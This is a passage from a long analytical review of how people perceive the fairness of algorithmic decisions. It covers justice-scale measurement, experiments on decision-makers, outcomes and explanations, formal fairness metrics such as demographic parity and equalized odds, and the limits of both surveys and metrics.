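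The same objection applies to comparisons of people and algorithms, but there appears to be no published test of whether a justice scale is invariant between the two. The closest work is in Moritz's (2025) dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, which includes an invariance test in an essay on how trust in algorithmic decisions depends on the outcome. The dissertation's essay on justice has no section on invariance.

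Starke and colleagues found 14 studies that compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, with conflicting results. Some of the conflict may come from differences in how people read the items. Even a finding of no difference is ambiguous. In the experiment by Ochmann and colleagues, rejected applicants gave an employee and a plain algorithm interpersonal scores only 0.02 apart on the seven-point scale. They may have felt equally respected by both, or they may have felt less respected by the algorithm but scored it about the same because they expected less of it.

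### Newer questionnaires

Since the review by Starke and colleagues, researchers have developed and validated several questionnaires about algorithms, but these measure things other than justice.

In *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) used three studies to build a measure of whether people think algorithmic decision-making systems are generally objective, ethical and good at their task. The first two beliefs resemble Leventhal's rules on bias and ethicality, but the scale's items are about algorithms as a class. The accountant might think that algorithms are generally objective and still think that the one at her firm used the wrong criteria. Researchers could use the scale alongside a justice scale to check how much of a fairness rating comes from opinions people already held.

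Two other questionnaires measure how much of a worker's management is automated. *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* (2024) reports a 20-item scale tested on 1,332 gig workers. *Algorithmic management* describes an 11-item scale, tested on 1,005 platform and traditional workers in Germany, that covers how far algorithms have taken over directing, scheduling, monitoring and feedback. Neither measures whether workers think this is fair, but both had their content, factor structure and discriminant validity checked on several samples, which is much more testing than most fairness questionnaires for algorithms have had.

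Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, draw on justice theory and focus groups with nine developers of machine-learning systems to propose that perceived fairness consists of transparency, accountability and representativeness. Their framework is conceptual and they leave the survey instrument to future work, so nobody can yet say whether survey answers would form those three dimensions. Developers may also overlook things that matter to the people their systems affect, such as courtesy, which none of the three dimensions obviously covers.

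Other researchers still write short scales for their own studies. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* measures distributive fairness with two items, one on whether similarly qualified people have the same chance and one on whether different demographic groups are equally likely to succeed. The items' alpha of 0.91 implies a correlation of 0.83 between them. Tolsdorf and colleagues flagged pairs of items with correlations of 0.80 or more as possibly redundant. Two items are also too few to test whether they form a factor of their own unless the analysis includes other scales from the survey.

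As of late 2026, no justice scale written for algorithms seems to have undergone the tests that Colquitt's did in 2001. Lindermayr and colleagues have not yet run the surveys and experiments they plan to use to validate their framework.

Tolsdorf and colleagues want researchers to develop scales together and keep a shared record of both successful and failed validations. Without such a record, it is hard to know how often the dimensions merge. A researcher who expected four factors and found one can average all the items, report a high alpha and publish the result as a study of perceived fairness, and readers could not tell that the four dimensions had merged into one.

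## What changes people's fairness ratings of algorithmic decisions?

Many experiments compare fairness ratings of a human decision-maker and an algorithm, but a difference in average ratings is hard to interpret without a test of measurement invariance. Comparisons are easier to interpret when all participants judge an algorithm and only the result or the explanation differs, because the questions then refer to the same kind of decision-maker.

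Early experiments focused mostly on who made the decision. Researchers have since paid more attention to the outcome people receive and what they are told about the process, and have found that the outcome affects fairness ratings far more than the decision-maker does.

### Human or algorithm

In 2018 Min Kyung Lee argued that people's reactions to algorithmic decisions depend on the task. As Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) summarise the idea in *AI Resource Allocation*, people see algorithms as fair and trustworthy at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, where consistency is an advantage, but as less fair at tasks that seem to need empathy or intuition, such as hiring.

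*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tries to explain why people object to algorithms in personnel decisions. It describes how Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. The analysts could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the company's engineers rejected them, and the head of the department concluded that they "should let people make people decisions".

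An algorithm ought to do well on two of Leventhal's rules, consistency and bias suppression. But Newman and colleagues expected people to mark it down on a third, accuracy, because they would assume that it left things out. The researchers call this belief reductionism. People first assume that an algorithm can only use what it can count, so it will miss qualities such as leadership. They then conclude that it cannot put the remaining facts in context, for example by noticing that a salesperson had a poor year because her biggest customer went bankrupt.

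In their experiments, participants read about a personnel decision and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the way the company decided, the process, the decision and the outcome were each fair. The table gives the average ratings for decisions made by people and by an algorithm.

| Decision | Participants | Human | Algorithm | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting or laying off half a workforce | 199 online workers | 4.92 | 4.21 | 0.50 |
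| A performance review | 197 students | 4.35 | 3.87 | 0.39 |
| A new personnel process for universities | 1,654 university staff | 3.52 | 3.35 | 0.11 |

The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a normal distribution and d is 0.50, a randomly chosen person who read about managers has about a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithm. If d is 0.11, the chance is 53%, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference.

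In the experiment on promotions and layoffs, participants thought that the algorithm considered more factors than managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average), but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential. Participants who thought it gave these qualities less consideration tended to rate the decision as less fair. This correlation does not show that the belief caused the rating, because someone who dislikes algorithms could rate them low on both.

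The university experiment is better evidence because the researchers also varied the factors at random. Some staff read that the process would consider profitability, hours worked and project completion, while others read that it would consider leadership skills, attitudes towards others and potential for growth. The countable factors lowered fairness ratings by 0.28, compared with 0.17 for using an algorithm. The two effects added up, so staff rated the algorithm lower even when it was supposed to consider leadership. Both averages in the table are below the scale's midpoint of 4. Only about 16% of the university's 13,000 employees took part.

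The performance-review experiment gave participants much more detail, telling them that the manager or the algorithm would evaluate sales figures, customer surveys and a video in which employees explained their year. Participants still agreed more strongly that the algorithm would "just reduce me to a number", so a lack of information about the criteria cannot fully explain the gap.

Newman and colleagues also tested decisions that combined algorithms and people. They asked 189 online workers about bonuses that a company set in one of four ways: by algorithm, by an algorithm whose results the personnel team could adjust by up to 10%, by a personnel team that could consult an algorithm, or by the team alone. Participants rated the two algorithm-led processes as less fair than the two human-led ones (d = 0.47). The researchers concluded that letting people make small adjustments does not make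 an algorithm seem fair. However, their statistical tests pooled several groups and did not directly compare the adjustable algorithm with the unadjustable one, so the adjustments may have helped a little.

The four statements in these experiments cover both process and outcome, although the paper is about procedural justice, so it is unclear which of the two the choice of decision-maker affected. Researchers who measured them separately have mostly found much smaller gaps between decision-makers.

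In the recruitment experiment by Ochmann and colleagues, applicants believed that either an employee or an algorithm had assessed a real application. Among those the researchers rejected, the plain algorithm scored 0.01 lower than the employee on procedural justice, 0.07 lower on informational justice, 0.02 higher on interpersonal justice and 0.26 higher on distributive justice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Given sampling error, the true procedural gap could be anywhere from 0.28 in the employee's favour to 0.26 in the algorithm's. If the questionnaires are comparable, this range is compatible with the gap of 0.17 among the university staff but not with the gaps of 0.71 and 0.48 in the other two experiments in the table.

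The tiny gap in interpersonal ratings is surprising, since the obvious complaint about algorithms is that they are impersonal. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Nadine Schlicker and colleagues for the view that human decision-makers tend to get higher interpersonal ratings because they can convey empathy and understanding. But the applicants to the market research pool never met the employee who was supposed to have assessed them, so they had no chance to see any empathy. An unseen person may therefore get interpersonal ratings little better than an algorithm's.

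### A field experiment in 39 courses

Esch, Fares and colleagues ran their own experiment in ordinary courses at a German university over four semesters. Students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics into an online tool. In some courses, the lecturer claimed to be allocating the topics personally. In others, the lecturer said that an AI would do it and that the lecturer would have no say. In fact, the same matching procedure allocated the topics in every course, and the lecturers who claimed to be deciding just paused for two or three minutes. The researchers also had some lecturers announce that the process was fair, while the others said nothing about fairness.

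The final sample was 329 students in 39 courses. They answered ten items adapted from Colquitt's scale. After the researchers removed one procedural item, a four-factor model fitted well on one index (CFI 0.97) and poorly on another (RMSEA 0.10). This is some evidence that the dimensions remain separate when people judge a decision that really affects them. The averages below, on a five-point scale, combine the relevant groups of students:

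| Dimension | Lecturer decided | "AI" decided | Process announced as fair | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 3.22 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Distributive | 3.76 | 3.72 | 3.78 | 3.69 |
| Interpersonal | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.32 | 4.26 |
| Informational | 3.82 | 3.86 | 3.90 | 3.77 |

The researchers had expected higher ratings for lecturers and for announced fairness. They tested both predictions with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For overall fairness, the Bayes factor for the decision-maker was 0.19, so the data were about five times as likely if the decision-maker made no difference as if it made one. The Bayes factor for the announcement was also 0.19, and those for the separate dimensions ranged from 0.17 to 0.20.

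This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects, and a very small effect would produce much the same data as no effect. The procedural gap of 0.18 is about 0.12 standard deviations, close to the gap among the university staff in the experiment by Newman and colleagues. With this many students, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly in the AI's favour to nearly half a point in the lecturer's.

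The setting also made it hard for an AI to seem cold, because the lecturer told students the results in every course, even when an AI had supposedly made the decision. Students may have had the same polite lecturer in mind when answering the interpersonal items in both cases. The experiment isolates the effect of calling the decision-maker an AI, not the broader effect of replacing the lecturer with one.

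### The result people get

The more favourable students thought their topic was, the higher they rated fairness on all four dimensions. The Bayes factor for overall fairness was about 5 × 10⁴², which is very strong evidence that the two are related but doesn't measure how strongly. The students also judged favourability themselves, just before or after rating fairness, so someone annoyed about the course for other reasons could have given low marks for everything. The field experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the relationship came from the topic students actually got.

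Ochmann and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they accepted or rejected applicants at random. Acceptance raised the distributive score by about three points on a seven-point scale, and the procedural, interpersonal and informational scores by about one point each. The experimental conditions together explained 64% of the variation in distributive scores, 31% in procedural, 24% in interpersonal and 17% in informational scores. Acceptance had the largest influence on all four scores, including the procedural score, even though accepted and rejected applicants had been through the same procedure.

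Esch, Werner and colleagues found the same thing with a broader sample of 929 participants, close to representative of German adults in age, gender and education. Each participant went through four scenarios in which an AI allocated tasks at work, working hours, allotment gardens or kindergarten places. They got what they had asked for in two of the four, chosen at random. Participants then answered the procedural and distributive parts of a German version of Colquitt's scale. Getting the preferred option substantially raised both scores, even though the allocations were imaginary.

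This pattern could arise because people tend to favour whatever serves their interests. They may also treat the result as evidence about a process they cannot see. Candidates may read the software's list of their appraisals and qualifications differently depending on the result, seeing it as objective if they were promoted and incomplete if they were passed over.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants rated a hiring algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of telling them that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

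However, the result may have influenced this questionnaire especially strongly, because two of its six items ask about the quality of the decisions rather than their fairness. People who think they are well qualified have good reason to lower their ratings of decision quality after a rejection, since they believe the algorithm has made a mistake. If a favourable result raised each fairness item by 0.5 and each quality item by 1.5, the average would rise by (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 6, or about 0.83, and 60% of that would come from the two quality items. The items' high alpha does not rule out such a difference between them.

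### What people are told

Researchers have used the word "transparency" for very different kinds of information, which partly explains why its effects seem inconsistent.

The short explanation in the recruitment experiment was that the algorithm would review applicants' demographic details and mindset, and would use data on earlier successful applicants to judge how well each applicant fitted the pool. This explanation raised the informational score by about half a point among both accepted and rejected applicants. Ochmann and colleagues had expected it to raise the procedural and distributive scores too, but its effects on them were small and not statistically significant.

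The explanation was also weak. People who had read it rated the transparency of the algorithm's reasoning 4.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.93 for those who had not. An explanation that reveals so little may not change people's opinion of a procedure much. A fuller one could lower their opinion, since some applicants would probably object to learning that their demographic details counted.

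Esch, Werner and colleagues tested three amounts of information. Some participants saw a blank screen before the result. Others read a short description of the factors the AI had considered and how it had weighed them against the available places. The rest got a description of the optimisation method, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. The researchers expected the short description to work best because they thought too much detail would overwhelm people. They found strong evidence against any overall difference, with Bayes factors of about 0.000 for both procedural and distributive scores.

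The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Ochmann and colleagues found that an explanation mainly changed informational justice, which Esch, Werner and colleagues did not measure. Their participants might well have thought the short description more thorough than a blank screen, but they had no way to report this on the questionnaire. The explanations also covered how the system worked in general, not why a particular person had missed out on a kindergarten place, which a disappointed parent would probably care about more.

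The announcement in the field experiment contained even less. The lecturers said that the process was fair without explaining why, so students could not check the claim. Esch, Fares and colleagues still recommend explaining allocation procedures to students, which is sensible because their experiment tested only reassurance without an explanation.

In *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory* (Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, rated hiring algorithms as fairer when they learned about the decision-making process as well as the outcomes. This was true even when the process used gender as a main factor. The crowdworkers had no result of their own to go on, so any description of the process probably affected their ratings more than it would for people the algorithm had assessed.

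The study also varied the outcomes for different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply for 60 jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, an algorithm could select 30 people from each group. The selection rates would be equal, but the algorithm would turn down half of the qualified men and none of the qualified women. It could instead select 40 men and 20 women, all of them qualified, and turn down a third of the qualified people in each group. Juijn and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred equal rates of false negatives (qualified people whom the algorithm rejects) to equal selection rates. Juijn's thesis on the same study adds that larger gaps between groups in either rate lowered the fairness ratings. The ratings evidently depended on the distribution of outcomes as well as on whether people had received an explanation.

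Binns and colleagues found that the style of an explanation mattered more when people could compare styles side by side (see the section on rewording). Esch, Fares and colleagues cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec, in which detailed information about a grading algorithm did not reduce distrust among students whose grades were lower than they had expected.

### Why do the results conflict?

Media coverage suggests that people think it unfair for organisations to make decisions with AI, while recent surveys suggest that they think it fair. *For me or against me?* uses fairness heuristic theory to explain this difference, looking at whether the decision favours the person and how fair the person thinks it is.

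The experiments conflict partly because only some participants had a result of their own to judge. Newman and colleagues' participants mostly read about an anonymous company's decisions about other people. They knew little apart from who or what had decided, so their general opinion of algorithms strongly influenced their ratings. The applicants to the research pool and the students choosing topics knew their own results. Procedural justice ratings for human and algorithmic decisions differed by about 0.12 standard deviations among the students and by close to zero among the rejected applicants.

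Realism matters too, but probably less. The German participants knew that their garden plots were imaginary, yet the result still had a very large influence on their ratings. Like the students and applicants, they learned whether they personally had won or lost.

The second reason is the task, as Lee argued. Esch, Fares and colleagues report that students in one study thought algorithmic university admissions fairer than a human committee, in both procedure and outcome. In a more recent study, students thought professors fairer than AI at grading. This may be because students want someone to understand the essay they wrote, whereas an admissions committee is a group of strangers reading a file. Allocating topics by preference is more mechanical than either task, which may be why the decision-maker made so little difference in the field experiment.

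Esch, Werner and colleagues tested the idea by asking participants to rate each allocation task on a scale from entirely human (0) to entirely mechanical (100). People who thought a task more mechanical rated the AI as fairer, both procedurally and distributively. But the average ratings of the four tasks were all between 44 and 50, with standard deviations of 27 to 29, so the analysis mainly compares different people's opinions of the same tasks. People who already like AI may be more willing to call a task mechanical, which could also produce this correlation. Lee's distinction is plausible, but this result supports it less strongly than an experiment comparing clearly mechanical tasks with clearly human ones would.

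Whether the result is good or bad could also change how much the decision-maker matters. Esch, Fares and colleagues found strong evidence against their prediction that the gap between lecturer and AI would be wider among disappointed students (a Bayes factor of 0.09). But getting the wrong presentation topic is a mild disappointment, and someone who has lost a job may care much more about whether a person looked at the case. The researchers suggest testing very unfavourable results, and note that an earlier study by Yalcin and colleagues found that the effect of the decision-maker depended on the result.

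There is clearer evidence that the effect of personal treatment depends on the outcome. In the recruitment experiment, the human-like "Emily" version of the algorithm raised the interpersonal score by 0.84 among rejected applicants and by 0.37 among accepted ones. This fits the long-standing finding that fair treatment matters more to people when the outcome is bad.

The last reason is that questionnaires measure different kinds of fairness. Scores on a measure that combines process and outcome will depend strongly on whether the decision is favourable, because the result has its largest effect on distributive justice. An explanation will change those scores less, because it mainly affects informational justice. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment and both be correct when one, using the combined measure, reports that only outcomes matter and the other, using an informational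 scale, reports that explanations matter too.

Some experiments also change several things at once. Suppose one group of applicants reads about an AI that works alone, explains nothing and rejects a strong candidate, while another reads about an AI that works with a recruiter, publishes its criteria and makes a sensible choice. The second group will give higher ratings, but this could be because of the recruiter, the criteria or the choice. The experiments by Newman and colleagues and by Ochmann and colleagues avoid this problem by varying each feature independently.

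### What would a single fairness question miss?

A company planning its rejection messages might consider two improvements to a plain algorithm: a human-like design such as Emily, or a short explanation. Averaging the four justice scores gives the following changes on the seven-point scale:

| Change | Average of the four scores | Implied change in willingness to recommend the company (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
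| Human-like design, after a rejection | +0.22 | +0.1 |
| Explanation, after a rejection | +0.24 | +0.3 |
| Acceptance instead of rejection | +1.68 | +4.3 |

As the previous section described, the human-like design mainly raised the interpersonal score, while the explanation mainly raised the informational score. The two improvements look interchangeable on the average score. If applicants find the company's messages rude, the company could not tell from the average that it should choose the human-like design.

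The last column uses another result from Ochmann and colleagues. They related the four scores to how likely people were to recommend the company to others. A one-point rise in distributive justice went with a rise of 0.91 in that answer, procedural justice with 0.66, interpersonal justice with 0.30 and informational justice with 0.16. Multiplying these by the changes in the four scores gives the implied effect of each improvement. For the human-like design, the sum is

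(−0.07 × 0.91) + (−0.25 × 0.66) + (0.84 × 0.30) + (0.36 × 0.16) ≈ 0.08

The large gain in interpersonal justice barely improves the company's reputation because the small apparent losses in procedural and distributive justice together nearly cancel its effect. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the design affects people's recommendations only through the four scores, and most of the small changes in those scores are within sampling error. But it shows how two changes with the same effect on average fairness could have different consequences.

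Rating the dimensions separately can also show where a general pattern stops holding. In the German study, whether people thought the task mechanical affected their distributive ratings more when they had missed out on their preferred option than when they had got it. For procedural ratings, there was strong evidence against any such difference. Esch, Werner and colleagues cautiously suggest that people judge their own result in light of the particular situation, while their opinion of the process is more stable.

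A high overall score can also hide a weak dimension. Students in the field experiment rated overall fairness at about 3.7 out of 5, whoever allocated the topics. Their interpersonal score was about 4.3, but their procedural score was only 3.1. A university that asked only about overall fairness would see a respectable score and probably leave the system alone. With the separate scores, it might try to improve the procedure, for example by letting students explain their preferences or ask for a change of topic.

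## Does a high perceived-fairness score show that a system is fair?

The students' university could not tell from high scores on all four dimensions whether the software favoured, for example, students whose first language was German. Someone would have to examine the software's decisions to find out.

Computer scientists usually assess whether a system is fair with formal fairness metrics. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, report more than fifty such metrics. Two of the best known are equal selection rates and equal error rates.

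Demographic parity is another name for equal selection rates. A system has equal error rates if, in each group, it rejects the same share of qualified people and selects the same share of unqualified people. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, set out this criterion under the name "equalized odds".

### A hiring example

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for a post at the accountant's firm, which uses software to choose whom to interview. Fifty of the older applicants are qualified, but only 20 of the younger ones are, because they have had less time to learn the work. In both groups, the software selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people. The last column shows what happens if the firm adjusts the software to select 50 younger applicants, the same number as older ones.

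| | Older | Younger, original software | Younger, adjusted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The adjustment equalises the software's selection rates but makes its previously equal error rates unequal. A qualified older applicant is now twice as likely as a qualified younger one to be turned down for an interview.

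The firm cannot fix this with a cleverer adjustment. A group's selection rate is

p × T + (1 − p) × F

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, T is the share of qualified people whom the software selects, and F is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. If T and F are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

(p₁ − p₂) × (T − F) = (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

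*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that the gap is zero only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or if T equals F, in which case the software is no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also covers a third criterion, that a given score should mean the same chance of being qualified in every group. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, no useful score can meet any two of the three criteria unless it predicts perfectly.

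Each metric also has its own weakness. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) quotes an objection by Hardt and colleagues that a firm can achieve equal selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. In the example, the firm could interview all 50 qualified older applicants and 50 randomly chosen younger ones, of whom only about 10 would be qualified.

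To calculate error rates, the firm has to know who was qualified, and it rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done. If it relies on past managers' judgements instead, and those managers underrated younger people, software that copies their prejudice could have equal error rates across age groups. Bargh and colleagues cite hiring as a case where such records may be unreliable.

### What the metrics cover

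Equal selection rates and equal error rates mainly concern distributive justice between groups. Equal selection rates resemble the equality rule, while equal error rates are closer to equity because they depend on whether qualified people get the result their qualifications merit. Equal error rates also relate to accuracy, one of Leventhal's procedural rules. Two other metrics, which Verheyden and colleagues included in a dashboard for recruiters, correspond to his rules on consistency and bias.

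| What people care about | Dimension | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its share | Distributive | Equal selection rates |
| Qualified people succeed, whatever their group | Distributive, and procedural (accuracy) | Equal error rates |
| Similar people get similar results | Procedural (consistency) | Share of the most similar candidates who got the same recommendation |
| Personal characteristics make no difference | Procedural (bias) | Share of candidates whose result would change if, for example, their gender did |
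| Having a say | Procedural (voice) | None |
| Being able to appeal | Procedural (correctability) | None |
| Courtesy and dignity | Interpersonal | None |
| Honest, adequate reasons | Informational | None established |

A firm could count appeals, but a low count might mean either that applicants were satisfied or that they could not find the form.

Researchers have begun to work on a metric for explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the quality, depth and tone of explanations across demographic groups. In its example, a hiring system rejects two equally qualified candidates, giving one a specific reason and advice on when to reapply, and the other a single vague sentence. A system that sent everybody the vague sentence would do well on the comparison across groups, although its applicants would probably give it low scores on Colquitt's informational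 items.

### The case for asking people

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a fair system must meet formal criteria that an auditor can verify, and that the people subject to its decisions must also judge it to be fair. They point out that formal metrics are weakest on respectful treatment, explanation and the right to contest a decision. They also argue that people will not trust or accept a system they consider unjust, even if it satisfies the metrics. Their framework is still in progress and has no results yet, so it does not provide evidence for these claims.

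Earlier research gives both points some support. People complained to Binns and colleagues that they could not negotiate with a computer. In the admissions survey that Starke and colleagues describe, students who thought the process was unfair were more willing to leave.

The consequences of perceived fairness are a better reason for an organisation to care about perceptions than for anyone to treat them as proof that a system is fair. People also leave because of fair decisions they dislike. Lindermayr and colleagues expect acceptance of a system to influence fairness judgements in turn, so scores might rise as people get used to it, even if its decisions don't change.

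### What respondents cannot see

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) tested whether people notice when a system has learned from skewed examples. In three online experiments, 769 participants saw images used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, which could lead the system to associate race with mood. Most participants noticed nothing wrong, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They mostly recognised bias when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race. A job applicant usually sees neither the training data nor anyone else's results, so she is in a worse position to notice bias.

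Giving people the metrics does not fully solve the problem. Verheyden and colleagues tested their dashboard on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Of the 70, 42 correctly named the group that the system disadvantaged most on a characteristic of their choice, but the median score on a test of their understanding of the dashboard was only 43%. Participants' self-assessed understanding correlated at just 0.26 with their test scores, but at 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics. The researchers wrote the test and made some questions deliberately hard, so the weak correlation is more informative than the low score. People who feel sure that they understand a system's fairness may therefore not actually understand it.

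Experts also worry about multiplicity, a less visible problem in which equally accurate models make different decisions about the same people. Suppose two models each judge 90 of the same 100 applicants correctly but make their 10 mistakes on different people. The models disagree about 20 applicants, whose results depend on which model the firm happened to buy.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 American crowdworkers to rate the fairness of an AI system before and after learning that an equally good system disagreed with it in some cases. Each participant read about a system for one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours or choosing which airline passengers to upgrade. The average rating did not change significantly, because ratings of the system's outcomes fell by 0.12 points per item on a seven-point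 scale while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13.

The participants did care how organisations deal with multiplicity. When choosing between two remedies, they picked a human expert 80% of the times it was offered, and a random choice only 28% of the times. They usually preferred even ignoring the second model to choosing at random. But for someone the system judges only once, the result is equally arbitrary under both of those options.

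Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may know too little about the technology to recognise the risk, or that experts may have overstated it. They cite the philosophical view that arbitrariness is unfair only when it is systematic, for example when every employer uses the same software and the same people fail everywhere. The study therefore cannot show whether participants overlooked a real unfairness or were right not to worry.

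### Self-interest and reassuring explanations

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports a hiring-algorithm experiment in which failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Seeing very unequal error rates, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered it by only 0.40. On these figures, someone who passed under the biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points higher than someone who failed under the unbiased one. The researchers assigned passes and failures at random, so passing was no evidence that the algorithm was fair.

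An explanation can also mislead. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) shows that a simplified explanation of a model can match most of the model's decisions and still look much fairer than the model.

Studies with real people suggest that such explanations could work. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) found in an experiment with more than 160 online workers that some styles of explanation increased confidence in an algorithm's fairness, while others were better at exposing problems. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used related information, as hiring software might use career breaks instead of gender. Explanations helped participants recognise the direct bias but made no significant difference to their fairness ratings when the bias was indirect.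 They also led participants to accept the models' biases and make less fair decisions themselves.

Starke and colleagues describe research in which an explanation lowered perceived fairness when it helped people see that a distribution was uneven, and raised it when it helped them see that the distribution was equal. Ratings should respond this way to an honest explanation, but they may respond the same way to a false one. Testing this would require giving people a false explanation and measuring their fairness ratings.

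### When people and metrics disagree

The two metrics conflicted in the hiring example because the groups had different shares of qualified people. Such differences cause a wider problem called infra-marginality. If groups differ in an underlying rate, such as how common a disease is, measures such as accuracy will usually differ too, even if the system applies the same standard to everyone.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how this affects fairness ratings. Participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. The researchers thought that underlying cancer rates would confuse people, so they gave the accuracy of a separate model for each race instead. In one question, these models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible versions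 of a joint system:

- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred joint systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models' accuracies differed by ten points, the unequal system had the highest average rating. Participants rated it significantly higher than the system with the average of the two accuracies for both races, and generally higher than the one with the better accuracy for both, although the evidence for the second difference was weaker.

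This last preference is strange, because 88% accuracy for both races would help patients of Race B without harming patients of Race A. The researchers suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a joint system could achieve 88% for both.

The ratings also depended on the likely cause of the gap. Participants usually rated the unequal system significantly higher than the others when the race with the better results had supplied less of the training data, but not when it had supplied more. They seem to have been more willing to accept a gap caused by the difficulty of the task than one caused by poor data collection. This distinction is sensible, and an auditor could not make it from error rates alone.

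However, all 85 participants had some familiarity with machine learning. Another 295 people started the survey, but the researchers removed their answers as incomplete or inconsistent. Other groups have preferred other criteria. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2019 American experiment in which equal selection rates came closest to people's idea of fairness in predicting crime and skin cancer. The crowdworkers in the hiring study by Juijn and colleagues preferred equal rates of wrongly rejected candidates. A survey is therefore a poor way to choose one metric for all cases, because the answer depends on the task and on what respondents know about the groups.

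People also disagree about whether the underlying differences are fair. Tong and colleagues cite data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. The gap may partly reflect policing, but neither a fairness survey nor a metric based on the same arrest records can establish how much of it does.

### Indicators instead of ratings at Kiva

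Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues used organisational justice for a different purpose. In their workshops, nine Kiva employees discussed what would make the lender's search results and emails fair, and the researchers used the three dimensions to organise the employees' concerns into indicators that Kiva could track. The table gives one indicator for each dimension, with examples of what Kiva could learn from its records and what it would still have to ask people.

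| Dimension | Indicator | What records could show | What only people could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Emotion in a borrower's photograph | Whether smiling borrowers get their loans funded sooner | Whether borrowers find the way Kiva presents them dignified |
| Procedural | Share of lenders who search for loans themselves instead of relying on recommendations | How much the software influences lending | Whether lenders feel free to choose |
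| Distributive | Funding rates by region and type of loan | Whether loans from some regions repeatedly go unfunded | Whether people think the difference is justified |

One unfunded loan means little, but a long run of them from the same region suggests a problem. Records cannot replace surveys, though. One employee mentioned lenders who had lost money because they did not understand that a loan might not be repaid. The misunderstanding is probably why they felt unfairly treated, but Kiva's records would include only the loss. Some of the proposed indicators also measure perceptions, such as users' opinions of the recommendation tools.

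Choosing indicators also involves judgements about fairness. One of the employees' most popular choices was the number of lenders who return, because more lending means more money for borrowers as a whole. But this number could rise while lenders kept choosing the same few kinds of borrower. The researchers haven't built the dashboard yet, so nobody knows how Kiva will deal with such conflicts.

### Whose perceptions count?

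The people a system judges know whether they could appeal and whether anyone was rude to them, but their own result affects their ratings. Onlookers have no result of their own to sway them, but they know only what a researcher tells them. Meyer and colleagues did not tell participants whether multiplicity affected a decision about them personally, and they expect fairness ratings would fall if participants learned that it did. Some decisions also affect the wider public. Tax audits, for example, affect everyone who pays tax, so a survey of only the people audited would leave out most of those concerned.

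Groups with different experience of discrimination may also judge the same system differently. In the third experiment on training data, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Hearing about discrimination seems to matter less than experiencing it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered only their procedural ratings, and the message explained about 1% of the variation in those ratings.

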